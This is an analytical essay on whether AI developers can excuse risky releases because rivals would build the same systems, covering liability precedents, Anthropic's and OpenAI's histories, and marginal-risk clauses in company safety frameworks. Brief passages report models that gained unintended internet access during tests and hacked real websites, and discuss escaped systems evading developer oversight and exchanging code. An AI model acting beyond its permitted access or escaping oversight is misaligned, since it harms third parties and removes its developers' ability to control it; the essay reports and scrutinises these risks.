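But the court also explained when such a claim could succeed. Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE*, a law firm's summary, reports that the judges saw no reason to dismiss a claim just because the defendant was one emitter among many, and that its liability should match its share of the emissions. RWE's official permits to run its power stations didn't help it, because under German law liability in these cases depends on whether the property owner has to put up with the result. The court also saw nothing abusive in suing a single company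 for a very small part of the cost, according to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025).

This approach counts only RWE's own emissions, so it doesn't matter whether another electricity company would have burned the coal if RWE hadn't. This is reasonable for carbon dioxide, but the approach would be much harder to apply to risks that overlap or depend on how competitors respond.

It is uncertain how far other judges will follow the reasoning. The court had already found no imminent danger, so its comments on liability were unnecessary to the result and don't bind anyone. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) suggests that the decision may matter much less for future claims than its reputation as a milestone implies.

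### When several AI models contribute

Suppose criminals use AI models from three companies to attack a hospital's computers, and patients die. The victims' families would have to show that each company had broken a duty of care, as the asbestos employers had, and overcome the objection that the criminals, not the companies, chose to attack the hospital. Even then, the companies' responsibility would depend on how the criminals had used the models.

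If each company's model wrote a part of the attack that the criminals couldn't have done without, each company is a but-for cause of the harm. The harm is indivisible, so Lord Justice Devlin's rule about the four attackers would make each company liable for all of it.

If the criminals used only one model, but the other two would have answered the same questions, the company that supplied it can make the replacement argument in its simplest form. Under a literal reading of the but-for test, the company did not cause the harm. Under NESS it is a cause and its competitors aren't, because only its answers were part of what actually happened. A court would have a strong practical reason to prefer the NESS result. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by making its model no more careful than anyone else's, just as an employer could have avoided liability by hiring workers who had already been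 heavily exposed to asbestos.

The third possibility is that the criminals got usable code from all three models and ran one version, but nobody knows which. This is close to *Fairchild*, since three models that write similar code probably do harm by the same mechanism. The evidence might be better than in the asbestos cases, because a company that runs its model on its own servers may have kept records of what the criminals asked. But if a company has published its model's weights, the criminals could have run the model on their own machines and left the company no record.

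Market shares would be a poor way to divide the damages, because AI models, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable, and their safeguards may differ a great deal.

Damages can do little about a catastrophe that leaves the companies bankrupt or the victims dead, so a court or regulator might have to decide in advance whether to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. It would then have to ask, as the Hague court did about Shell, whether the order would achieve anything. If competitors already sell an equally capable and dangerous model, blocking the release is like making Shell stop reselling diesel. If they would need a year to build one, the release is more like a new coal mine, and the claim that someone else will supply the same thing needs much more evidence.

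## The argument that a careful firm is better than the firms that would take its place

Some AI developers claim that the world is safer with them in the industry than without them. This is a stronger claim than a coal company makes when it says somebody else will dig the coal, since the coal company claims only that its own mine makes no difference.

We can call the first claim the weak replacement argument and the second the strong one. The weak argument may excuse a firm, but it gives the firm no reason to exist, since leaving the market would change nothing if entering it changed nothing. Under the strong argument, leaving would be a mistake because whoever took over would do more damage, which is roughly the reason the older chemist gave George.

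A developer might argue that its new model did no harm, because rivals would have released an equally capable one within weeks, and also that its safety research has changed the whole field. These arguments are in tension, because the first assumes that rivals would have replaced the firm's model and the second assumes that they would not have replaced its research. The assumptions could both be true, since many companies want to sell powerful models and fewer want to publish embarrassing facts about them, but the firm has to show that each one is.

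### Four premises

The strong argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this developer builds it.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk through its research, its example and its influence on policy.
3. It couldn't do this nearly as well without frontier models and the revenue from selling them.
4. The harm it adds, through its own models and by speeding up its rivals, is smaller than the harm it prevents.

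An invented example shows how much depends on the last premise. Suppose that without the careful developer, its rivals together pose a 10% risk of catastrophe. The developer enters, adds 1 point of risk of its own, and publishes methods that cut the rivals' risk by a fifth, to 8%. The total falls to about 9%, so its entry reduces the risk. Now suppose that its entry also makes the rivals hurry, which would raise their risk to 12% without the new methods. The methods cut that to 9.6%, and the developer's own point brings the total to 10.6%, which is higher than the original 10%. In this example, entry increases the total risk if hurrying would add more than 1.25 points to the rivals' risk before the methods reduce it. Nobody knows the real figures, and a fairly small error in them could reverse the conclusion.

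### A succession of careful firms

The argument is older than most of the companies that use it. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit between them. Google already owned DeepMind, whose founders had also worried about the dangers of AI and had asked for an ethics board when they sold the company. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. Its 2018 charter contains the third premise, that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

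The charter also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The strong argument should imply such a promise, since a firm that exists to improve the outcome should be willing to step aside for one that would do better.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has set out the argument in much more detail. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) describes three kinds of good that the company thinks it can do because its models are among the most capable in the world. It can put extra effort into especially beneficial uses, such as life sciences. It can work out how to make safety practices cheap enough for a competitive company to adopt, which it says outsiders could only theorise about. And it can tell governments and the public what frontier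 models do, more credibly than it otherwise could. Anthropic expects this last benefit even if no rival copies its practices.

Anthropic concluded that the direct risks from its models were low and that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It added that if the risks rose, the case for its work would depend more on the benefits. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a related reason for not stopping alone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful firms would set the pace of development, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

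In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section on the benefits, and the verdict was the same as in February. According to a story on Webull, Anthropic said that its models still passed the test but that the balance could shift as its systems grew more capable.

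The history of AI firms poses a problem for this argument. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build a safer company, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to it. Critics point out that every new firm can say it is more careful than the existing ones.

Every entrant could be right that it is more careful than its rivals, and the total risk could still rise. Suppose the first developer in a field poses a 4% risk of catastrophe, the second an independent 3% and the third an independent 2%. Each newcomer is the most careful firm in the field when it arrives, yet the total risk rises from 4% to almost 9%. So being safer than its rivals isn't enough, and a newcomer also has to reduce what they build or change how they build it. Careless firms can make the same argument, but that doesn't make it false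 when a careful firm makes it, so we still have to examine its premises one by one.

### Coming anyway, but when?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as inevitable. Many people who disagree with him about much else would accept that claim. Whether it is true depends on whose choices we treat as fixed. One company probably can't prevent powerful AI by closing, but if all the companies developing it closed, they could at least delay it.

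Anthropic seems to agree. Its August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful, verifiable and effective way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible. This position is consistent, because a fisherman can favour a quota and keep fishing until there is one. But he can't treat the emptying of the lake as inevitable when he is one of the few people emptying it. He also has to ask whether his fishing makes the quota more likely, perhaps by giving him a say in the negotiations, or less likely, by giving the others a reason to fish faster.

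The argument also depends on when another firm would have built the same system. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks that Anthropic probably has the most capable AI models in the world. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than anything it had released and which it had no plans to sell. If no rival had an equal at the time, "somebody would have built it anyway" means that somebody would have built it later. A safety researcher would want those extra months more than anything else. So the better a firm is at staying ahead, as the third premise requires, the less of its work it can call inevitable.

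### Did the newcomers speed up the race?

The best-known example of one company hurrying another is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had been cautious about releasing its own chatbots, but it announced a competitor, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but used it for research rather than releasing it. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

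Both sides can cite this episode. Anthropic held back and a rival took its place within months, which supports the first premise. But the rival was OpenAI, which had itself used the strong argument to justify entering the field. If Google would otherwise have kept its chatbots in the laboratory for another year, then a company founded to make AI safer brought the commercial race forward by about a year. It's hard to be confident of this, because another company might have put the same pressure on Google.

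In its February report, Anthropic acknowledges several ways it may now be speeding up its competitors. They can train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation), which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They can also learn from leaks, or work out from Anthropic's products which methods succeed. Its sales show investors that AI can make money, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to produce more. Anthropic admits that rivals may therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner, without matching safeguards. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has clearly had a large effect on OpenAI.

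Whether faster progress is bad is a separate question, and the February report gives reasons on both sides. A faster pace leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to pass laws. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. With faster progress, powerful AI might also arrive while computing power is still fairly scarce, which would limit how suddenly things could change afterwards. And it might arrive while developers still use training methods similar to today's, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals.

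The point about democracies is weaker than it looks when other people distil the company's models. If a laboratory in an authoritarian state can copy much of what Claude does, Anthropic's progress speeds up both sides and may not widen the gap between them.

Anthropic says that these effects are hard to quantify and treats them as a caveat to its finding that risks are low. This is honest, but it leaves the cost-benefit test seriously incomplete. The company weighs a list of benefits against the small direct risks from its own models, without putting a figure on what may be the largest harm it causes. In the invented example above, that would be like comparing the 1 point of risk the developer adds with the 2 points its methods remove, and mentioning the hurrying in a footnote.

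### Do careful practices spread?

Some of Anthropic's practices have spread. It published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and Williams and colleagues later found that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Anthropic also says that other organisations have built systems inspired by Clio, its tool for studying how people use AI models.

It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without Anthropic. Governments were also pushing for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and some might have done so even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic invented these frameworks but has since loosened its own, so a rival that wants to do the same can now cite its example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many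 people had relied on when making important decisions.

Safety practices probably spread most easily when they also make a better product, since customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent things. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI on human preferences partly as safety research, and it later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to use to set off the AI boom. The strong argument depends on rivals also copying measures that lose them sales, such as delaying a release, and there is less evidence that they do. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos Preview model in 2026, and by August OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra. But OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, so it might have done the same without Anthropic's example.

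The supposedly less careful firm can also influence the more careful one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during tests, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported another lapse, a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted eleven months. These lapses don't show that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, and it disclosed much of this voluntarily. But the second premise depends on how much a careful developer differs from an ordinary one, and these mistakes make that difference look smaller.

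Anthropic's record on policy is mixed too. The company supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for officials to have the power to stop or discourage a release that carries a serious danger of catastrophe. A firm that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably not ask for that. Its August report listed its opposition to federal pre-emption, which would let national rules override state laws, among the benefits it had provided. Yet by October Anthropic was defending a leaked draft bill that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than an earlier proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A company can consistently oppose pre-emption unless it comes with good federal rules, but it is still risky to count a company's influence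 as a benefit before knowing what it will ask for.

The replacement argument also applies to the benefits of a firm's products. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. In October 2026 a flaw in PHP affected about 70% of the world's websites, and Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, notes that the security firms that discovered it had used AI tools from OpenAI and Google. Those tools could presumably have found some of the 33,000 flaws too, so Anthropic can't count them all as its own contribution.

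### Paying for a place at the frontier

Critics of the strong argument often focus on its third premise. Donors can't pay for frontier models, so a developer has to raise money from investors and computing companies that expect a return and have leverage over it. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's biggest backer, and he returned within five days. If this is what happens when a board tries to exercise control, the careful developer may have to give up its carefulness and behave like any other company to stay in the competition, where that carefulness was supposed to be useful.

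Anthropic is about to face more of this pressure because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, one of which is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. If that happened, staying at the frontier would defeat Anthropic's purpose of making AI safer.

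The same month Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces. It includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with his own list, which included the delay to Mythos, aggressive filters on biology, a clash with the American defence department, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot in these cases, though he thinks other considerations forced it to in several of them.

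Amodei's list is good evidence against the cynical view that Anthropic cares only about profit. It is weaker evidence for the strong argument, which is about effects, because sincere people can still make a race worse. The comment about second place also shows how a company could use the argument to reject precautions with a clear conscience. If only the leader can do safety work, any precaution that would make the company lose its lead is bad for safety. Anthropic says it doesn't think it should keep its position no matter what. The February report's discussion of benefits would be more convincing if it said when Anthropic would give that position up.

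Some of the work doesn't require leading or selling anything. Universities and non-profit organisations can test other developers' models if given enough access. They can't learn first-hand what it costs to run safeguards on a product with millions of users, so the third premise is partly true. But it doesn't follow that the firm has to be first.

### The donor and the employee

A donor can make the same argument about a grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI's founders had already announced pledges of $1 billion, so the foundation didn't expect its money to matter much. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and have some say over safety and governance.

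This combines the weak argument with the strong one. The grant would add little to OpenAI's capabilities because others were paying for them anyway, and the board seat would improve the outcome because nobody else was likely to use it in the same way. That was reasonable in 2017, when $30 million was about 3% of the pledges. But the influence didn't last as long as the company. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and the directors who tried to remove Altman two years later failed. We don't know what Karnofsky achieved on the board, or what OpenAI would have done with someone else in the seat, so this evidence alone doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

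For employees, the standard treatment of this argument is a 2014 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference". He argued that many people could do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving much of the money away than by working for a charity, because someone nearly as good would fill the charity job, while whoever took the well-paid job in their place probably wouldn't donate the salary. By the same reasoning, a person who works in an objectionable industry does less harm than it seems, since somebody else would have done the job anyway. MacAskill was more cautious in a 2017 article with Benjamin Todd, which argued that it is nearly always a mistake to take a seriously harmful job, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

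Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company would prevent 10 units of harm and the next-best candidate would prevent 8. By taking the job, she prevents only 2 more units, plus whatever good the other candidate does elsewhere. An engineer who makes the models more capable can likewise subtract the harm the next-best candidate would have done from the harm he does. But both calculations assume a fixed number of vacancies, as in George's case. If a company will hire anyone good enough, each engineer who joins may add to the staff instead of taking another candidate's place.

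Staff who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to stay. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davis quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, as replying that Coxon was right and that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe.

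Hubinger's position is coherent if he thinks the chance would be higher without people like him. But the replacement calculation leaves out the effect of Coxon's public resignation, which drew a senior colleague into giving a number that voters and regulators might want to know. Anthropic can presumably hire someone to do Coxon's work, but that person will not have made a public protest.

### Who does the sum?

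Mowshowitz says of Anthropic's cost-benefit verdict that "they would think that". He can see both sides of the argument but says the company obviously can't be objective about it. Anthropic's procedures only partly deal with this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision about the company's plans. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

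Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also let the trust request a review, but it had not requested one for the August report. The conditions for outside reviewers are sensible, and Anthropic's chief executive could not meet them. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

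One useful outside check came in May 2026, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its review of one section of the February report. That section covered the risk that Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, in AI or another field. Anthropic had called this risk very low. METR agreed, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to support that conclusion.

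Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. It used the survey mainly as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

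METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

In the first outside review of a fairly narrow claim about one risk from existing models, METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The review didn't cover the sections on sabotage or on chemical and biological weapons. It also left out Anthropic's discussion of acceleration, its list of benefits and the cost-benefit test. The last three are much harder to check than whether a model can do a junior researcher's job.

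An interested party's estimate can still be correct, and Anthropic has sometimes revised its own estimates in a direction unfavorable to itself, as it did in August. In the foreword to the company's public benefit report, its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. An outside judge of the strong argument would need to estimate how soon rivals would have matched each of Anthropic's models, which costly precautions they adopted because of Anthropic, and how much of their hurry was a response to it. Competition authorities make similar rough estimates when they decide whether to allow a merger, using internal documents they can force the companies to hand over.

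## Marginal risk in the safety policies of AI companies

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Some developers also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival is less careful, which makes the replacement argument part of company policy. Whether that is reasonable depends heavily on what they compare their models with.

### Choosing a baseline

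Suppose a company is about to release a model, and an amateur who uses it would have a 12% chance of succeeding at a damaging cyberattack. Without any AI, his chance would be 2%. With the best models of 2023 it would be 3%, with the company's previous model 9%, and with a competitor's current model 11%. It is therefore correct to say that the new model adds 10, 9, 3 or 1 percentage points of risk, depending on the baseline.

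The human baseline and the 2023 baseline are fixed, so the marginal risk measured against them grows as models become more dangerous. The other two baselines, the company's previous model and the competitor's model, change as new models are released. They help show what one release changes, but the marginal figure can stay at 1 point for years while the danger increases.

A company may use both a fixed baseline and a comparison with rivals. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023. A rival's release can't change that baseline, but Anthropic may still consider rivals when it decides what to do about a model that has crossed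 the threshold.

Williams and colleagues point out that other industries use marginal risk differently. In European transport regulation, for example, the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Both approaches compare a product with what others have built, but GAMAB requires a new railway to be as safe as good existing ones, while an AI company that compares itself with a careless rival is permitted to become less safe than it was.

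The closest precedent they mention is research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds fairly little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen would add a new danger. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so a careless one can't lower the standard very far. AI developers have been regulated much less strictly. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they can apparently compare a model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft, but it is less clear whether they can make that comparison when deciding on other safeguards.

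### Six companies' clauses

The six companies that Williams and colleagues identified in October 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies' clauses differ a lot in how much they allow.

OpenAI's clause on marginal risk is the most detailed. Its first framework, in 2023, had no such clause, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does. The clause, which Williams and colleagues reprint, applies if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened and judging that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's,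 and share information to support that claim.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The existing thresholds still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The clause on rivals therefore presumably remained in place that autumn.

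Google DeepMind has changed its position more than once. Its original framework, in 2024, made no comparison with competitors. In February 2025 the company added that it might adopt its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower security provision, under which it may recommend less protection for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The company also maintained that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry applies them. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that Google revised the framework again in September 2026, raising its security level for three types of dangerous capability and starting to track some risks before they reach its red lines.

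Meta's clause, from its first framework in February 2025, goes furthest in principle. A model meets Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. If either model were unavailable, the attacker could use the other, so on a literal reading neither is critical. This is the same problem as the two gunmen, and Meta's definition leads to the conclusion that Parfit called absurd. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

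Microsoft considers how much a model helps beyond currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, which may or may not include other companies' models. These clauses sound milder than OpenAI's because neither company says it will lower a safeguard when a rival misbehaves, but their use could be harder for outsiders to notice. OpenAI has to announce an exception, whereas a company that builds the comparison into its threshold can conclude that its model never crossed the threshold and so has no exception to announce.

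### How Anthropic changed its starting point

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, set a limit that was close to absolute. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and even then it would act only in consultation with governments.

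In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since doing so would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this made all its commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to pause as binding.

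Under its previous safety policy, Anthropic planned for strong safeguards and might relax them if other companies were careless. Under the third version, from February 2026, it promises a lower level of safeguards regardless of what other companies do, and aims for a higher level if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any safeguards already in place.

The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, and to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. For the industry, it recommends a much more demanding standard, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded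 attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security good enough to stop theft by a hostile state.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research organisation that grades the security of AI models, had called its highest security level "currently not possible".

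Some of these reasons have little to do with competitors. A developer with no rivals would also struggle with ambiguous tests and be unable to reach an impossible level of security. But it could keep its promise by not building the model. Anthropic rejects that option because it worries that if it paused alone, the least careful firms would set the pace, which it calls a collective action problem.

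The new argument, that stopping could make the world less safe, is the strong replacement argument. In the 2024 footnote, Anthropic said only that its own contribution would be small.

### Disclosure in place of a limit

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The risks from a rival's model may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but the rival could avoid them, and so could all the developers together.

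The policy partly guards against the misuse of such an argument. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Under this policy, none of the three developers in the earlier example could report only the 2.88 points it added.

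Anthropic has further duties if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also explain any benefits of going ahead, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties are in addition to the approval that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give when the analysis plays a "major role" in the decision.

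These requirements make it harder for executives to use the argument casually. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high, and someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role or only a supporting one. If the chief executive sincerely thought that the benefits justified a release and that the comparison with rivals was secondary, the ordinary procedure would apply.

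More importantly, none of these steps limits how much risk Anthropic can accept. With the necessary approvals, it could conclude that the risk was very high, explain this clearly, and go ahead. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing even in cases that its specific commitments about competitors don't cover, but this is a much weaker assurance than the one it gave in 2023.

### When matching a laxer rival changes nothing

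The basic argument for matching a laxer rival is quite good in one kind of case. Suppose 100 criminals want AI help with an attack, and a rival's model will give it to all of them. A second company can then drop its safeguards without increasing the number of attacks, because anyone it would have turned away could go to the rival.

Williams and colleagues point out that, even if the two models are equally capable, this reasoning holds only if the criminals know about the laxer model and can easily switch to it. Switching may not be easy if they have to run the model on their own computers. Suppose only 80 of the 100 criminals know about it, and only 60 of those would take the trouble to switch. The rival's model then helps 60 criminals. If a better-known company drops its safeguards too, all 100 get help, an increase of two-thirds, even though the same capability was already available elsewhere.

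The remaining condition is that the two models don't complement each other. One may be better at finding flaws in software and the other at writing code to exploit them. In that case the 60 criminals who already use the rival's model would also benefit from the second one. Williams and colleagues question whether criminals always know about the laxer model and can switch easily, and they think a second model would probably give them some extra help.

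The conditions are easiest to meet when a rival has published its model's weights and a company is deciding only how strongly to guard an equally capable model against theft. Thieves gain little by stealing that model when they can download the rival's for free. Published weights also cannot be recalled, whereas a rival that sells access to its model can later tighten its safeguards, leaving any company that relaxed its own in response with the weaker ones. Google's clause on security is therefore easier to defend than a general right to match a competitor.

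Accidents are different, because the people they hurt aren't looking for a dangerous model. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful medical advice to 1 in 100,000 of them each year, harming 100 people. A more careful company has 50 million users and harms 1 in a million of them, or 50 people. If it relaxes its safeguards to match the rival, it will harm 500. The yearly total rises from 150 to 600, and the rival's weak safeguards do nothing to reduce that increase.

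If strict safeguards annoy customers and drive them to the rival, as the company might argue, that can reduce the benefit of being careful, but it doesn't usually cancel it. If 20 million people switched, the rival would harm 300 people and the careful company 30, for a total of 330, which is still much better than 600. The safeguards would achieve nothing only if every customer left.

The replacement argument is also weak for loss of control, where an AI system escapes its developer's oversight. As with the two careless laboratories, a second developer's risk adds to the first's unless their systems are likely to fail together. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. A second system can therefore add danger even if its capability and safeguards match the first's exactly, whereas a criminal who already gets help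 from one lax model doesn't need another.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk could rule out most of these cases if the company applied it carefully. OpenAI limits the adjustment to the capability area where the rival has fallen short, so a rival's poor protection against cyberattacks would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

### Judging a rival from outside

A company that wants to lower its safeguards to match a rival's has to make difficult judgements about what the rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether lowering its own would increase the total risk. Anthropic had full access to Claude Opus 4, but when it released the model in 2025, it still hadn't determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold for stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. For a competitor's model, it may have to rely on published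 test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or flattering.

Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them, and a model's answers may not show what its developer did before releasing it. Williams and colleagues note that developers themselves don't seem to have rigorous methods for measuring how well their safeguards work.

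Suppose a company is 80% sure that a rival's model is as capable as its own, 80% sure that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and 80% sure that lowering its own safeguards to match would do no further harm. If those judgements are independent, it should be only about 51% sure that all three are right. Its judgements may also be biased, since a company under commercial pressure has a reason to think its rivals are capable and careless.

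Developers could reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" the facts is demanding. A company that took it seriously would probably use the clause rarely, or mainly in response to models with published weights, which it can examine itself.

### The least careful firm and the smallest step

Even companies with perfect information could lower the standard by matching each other. Suppose nine developers block 95% of dangerous requests and a tenth blocks 50%. If all nine may match the tenth, the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would help only a little, because blocking 51% would satisfy it. The main protection is again the condition that total risk must not meaningfully increase.

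Companies have reasons not to lower their safeguards that far. Customers and employees may prefer a developer with a good safety record. Williams and colleagues also point out that lowering a safeguard could increase a company's legal liability, since it would be hard to call a harm unforeseeable after introducing a measure to prevent it. These pressures are strongest for harms that people notice and can trace to a company, and much weaker for a small increase in the chance of something that hasn't happened yet.

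The standard can also fall gradually. In the cyberattack example, the competitor's model gave an amateur an 11% chance of success and the new one gave him 12%. Suppose the competitor responds with a model that raises it to 13%, and the companies keep taking turns. After ten such increases, the chance is 21%. Each company can say that its latest model added only 1 percentage point to what was already available, but an amateur without AI would have had a 2% chance, so together the models have added 19 points.

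A company can also make its marginal risk look smaller by dividing the same progress into more releases. If its policy allows each release to add at most 2 points of risk, five releases can add 10. A limit on how much risk a company may add each year would prevent this, although the total permitted across all companies would still grow with the number of companies.

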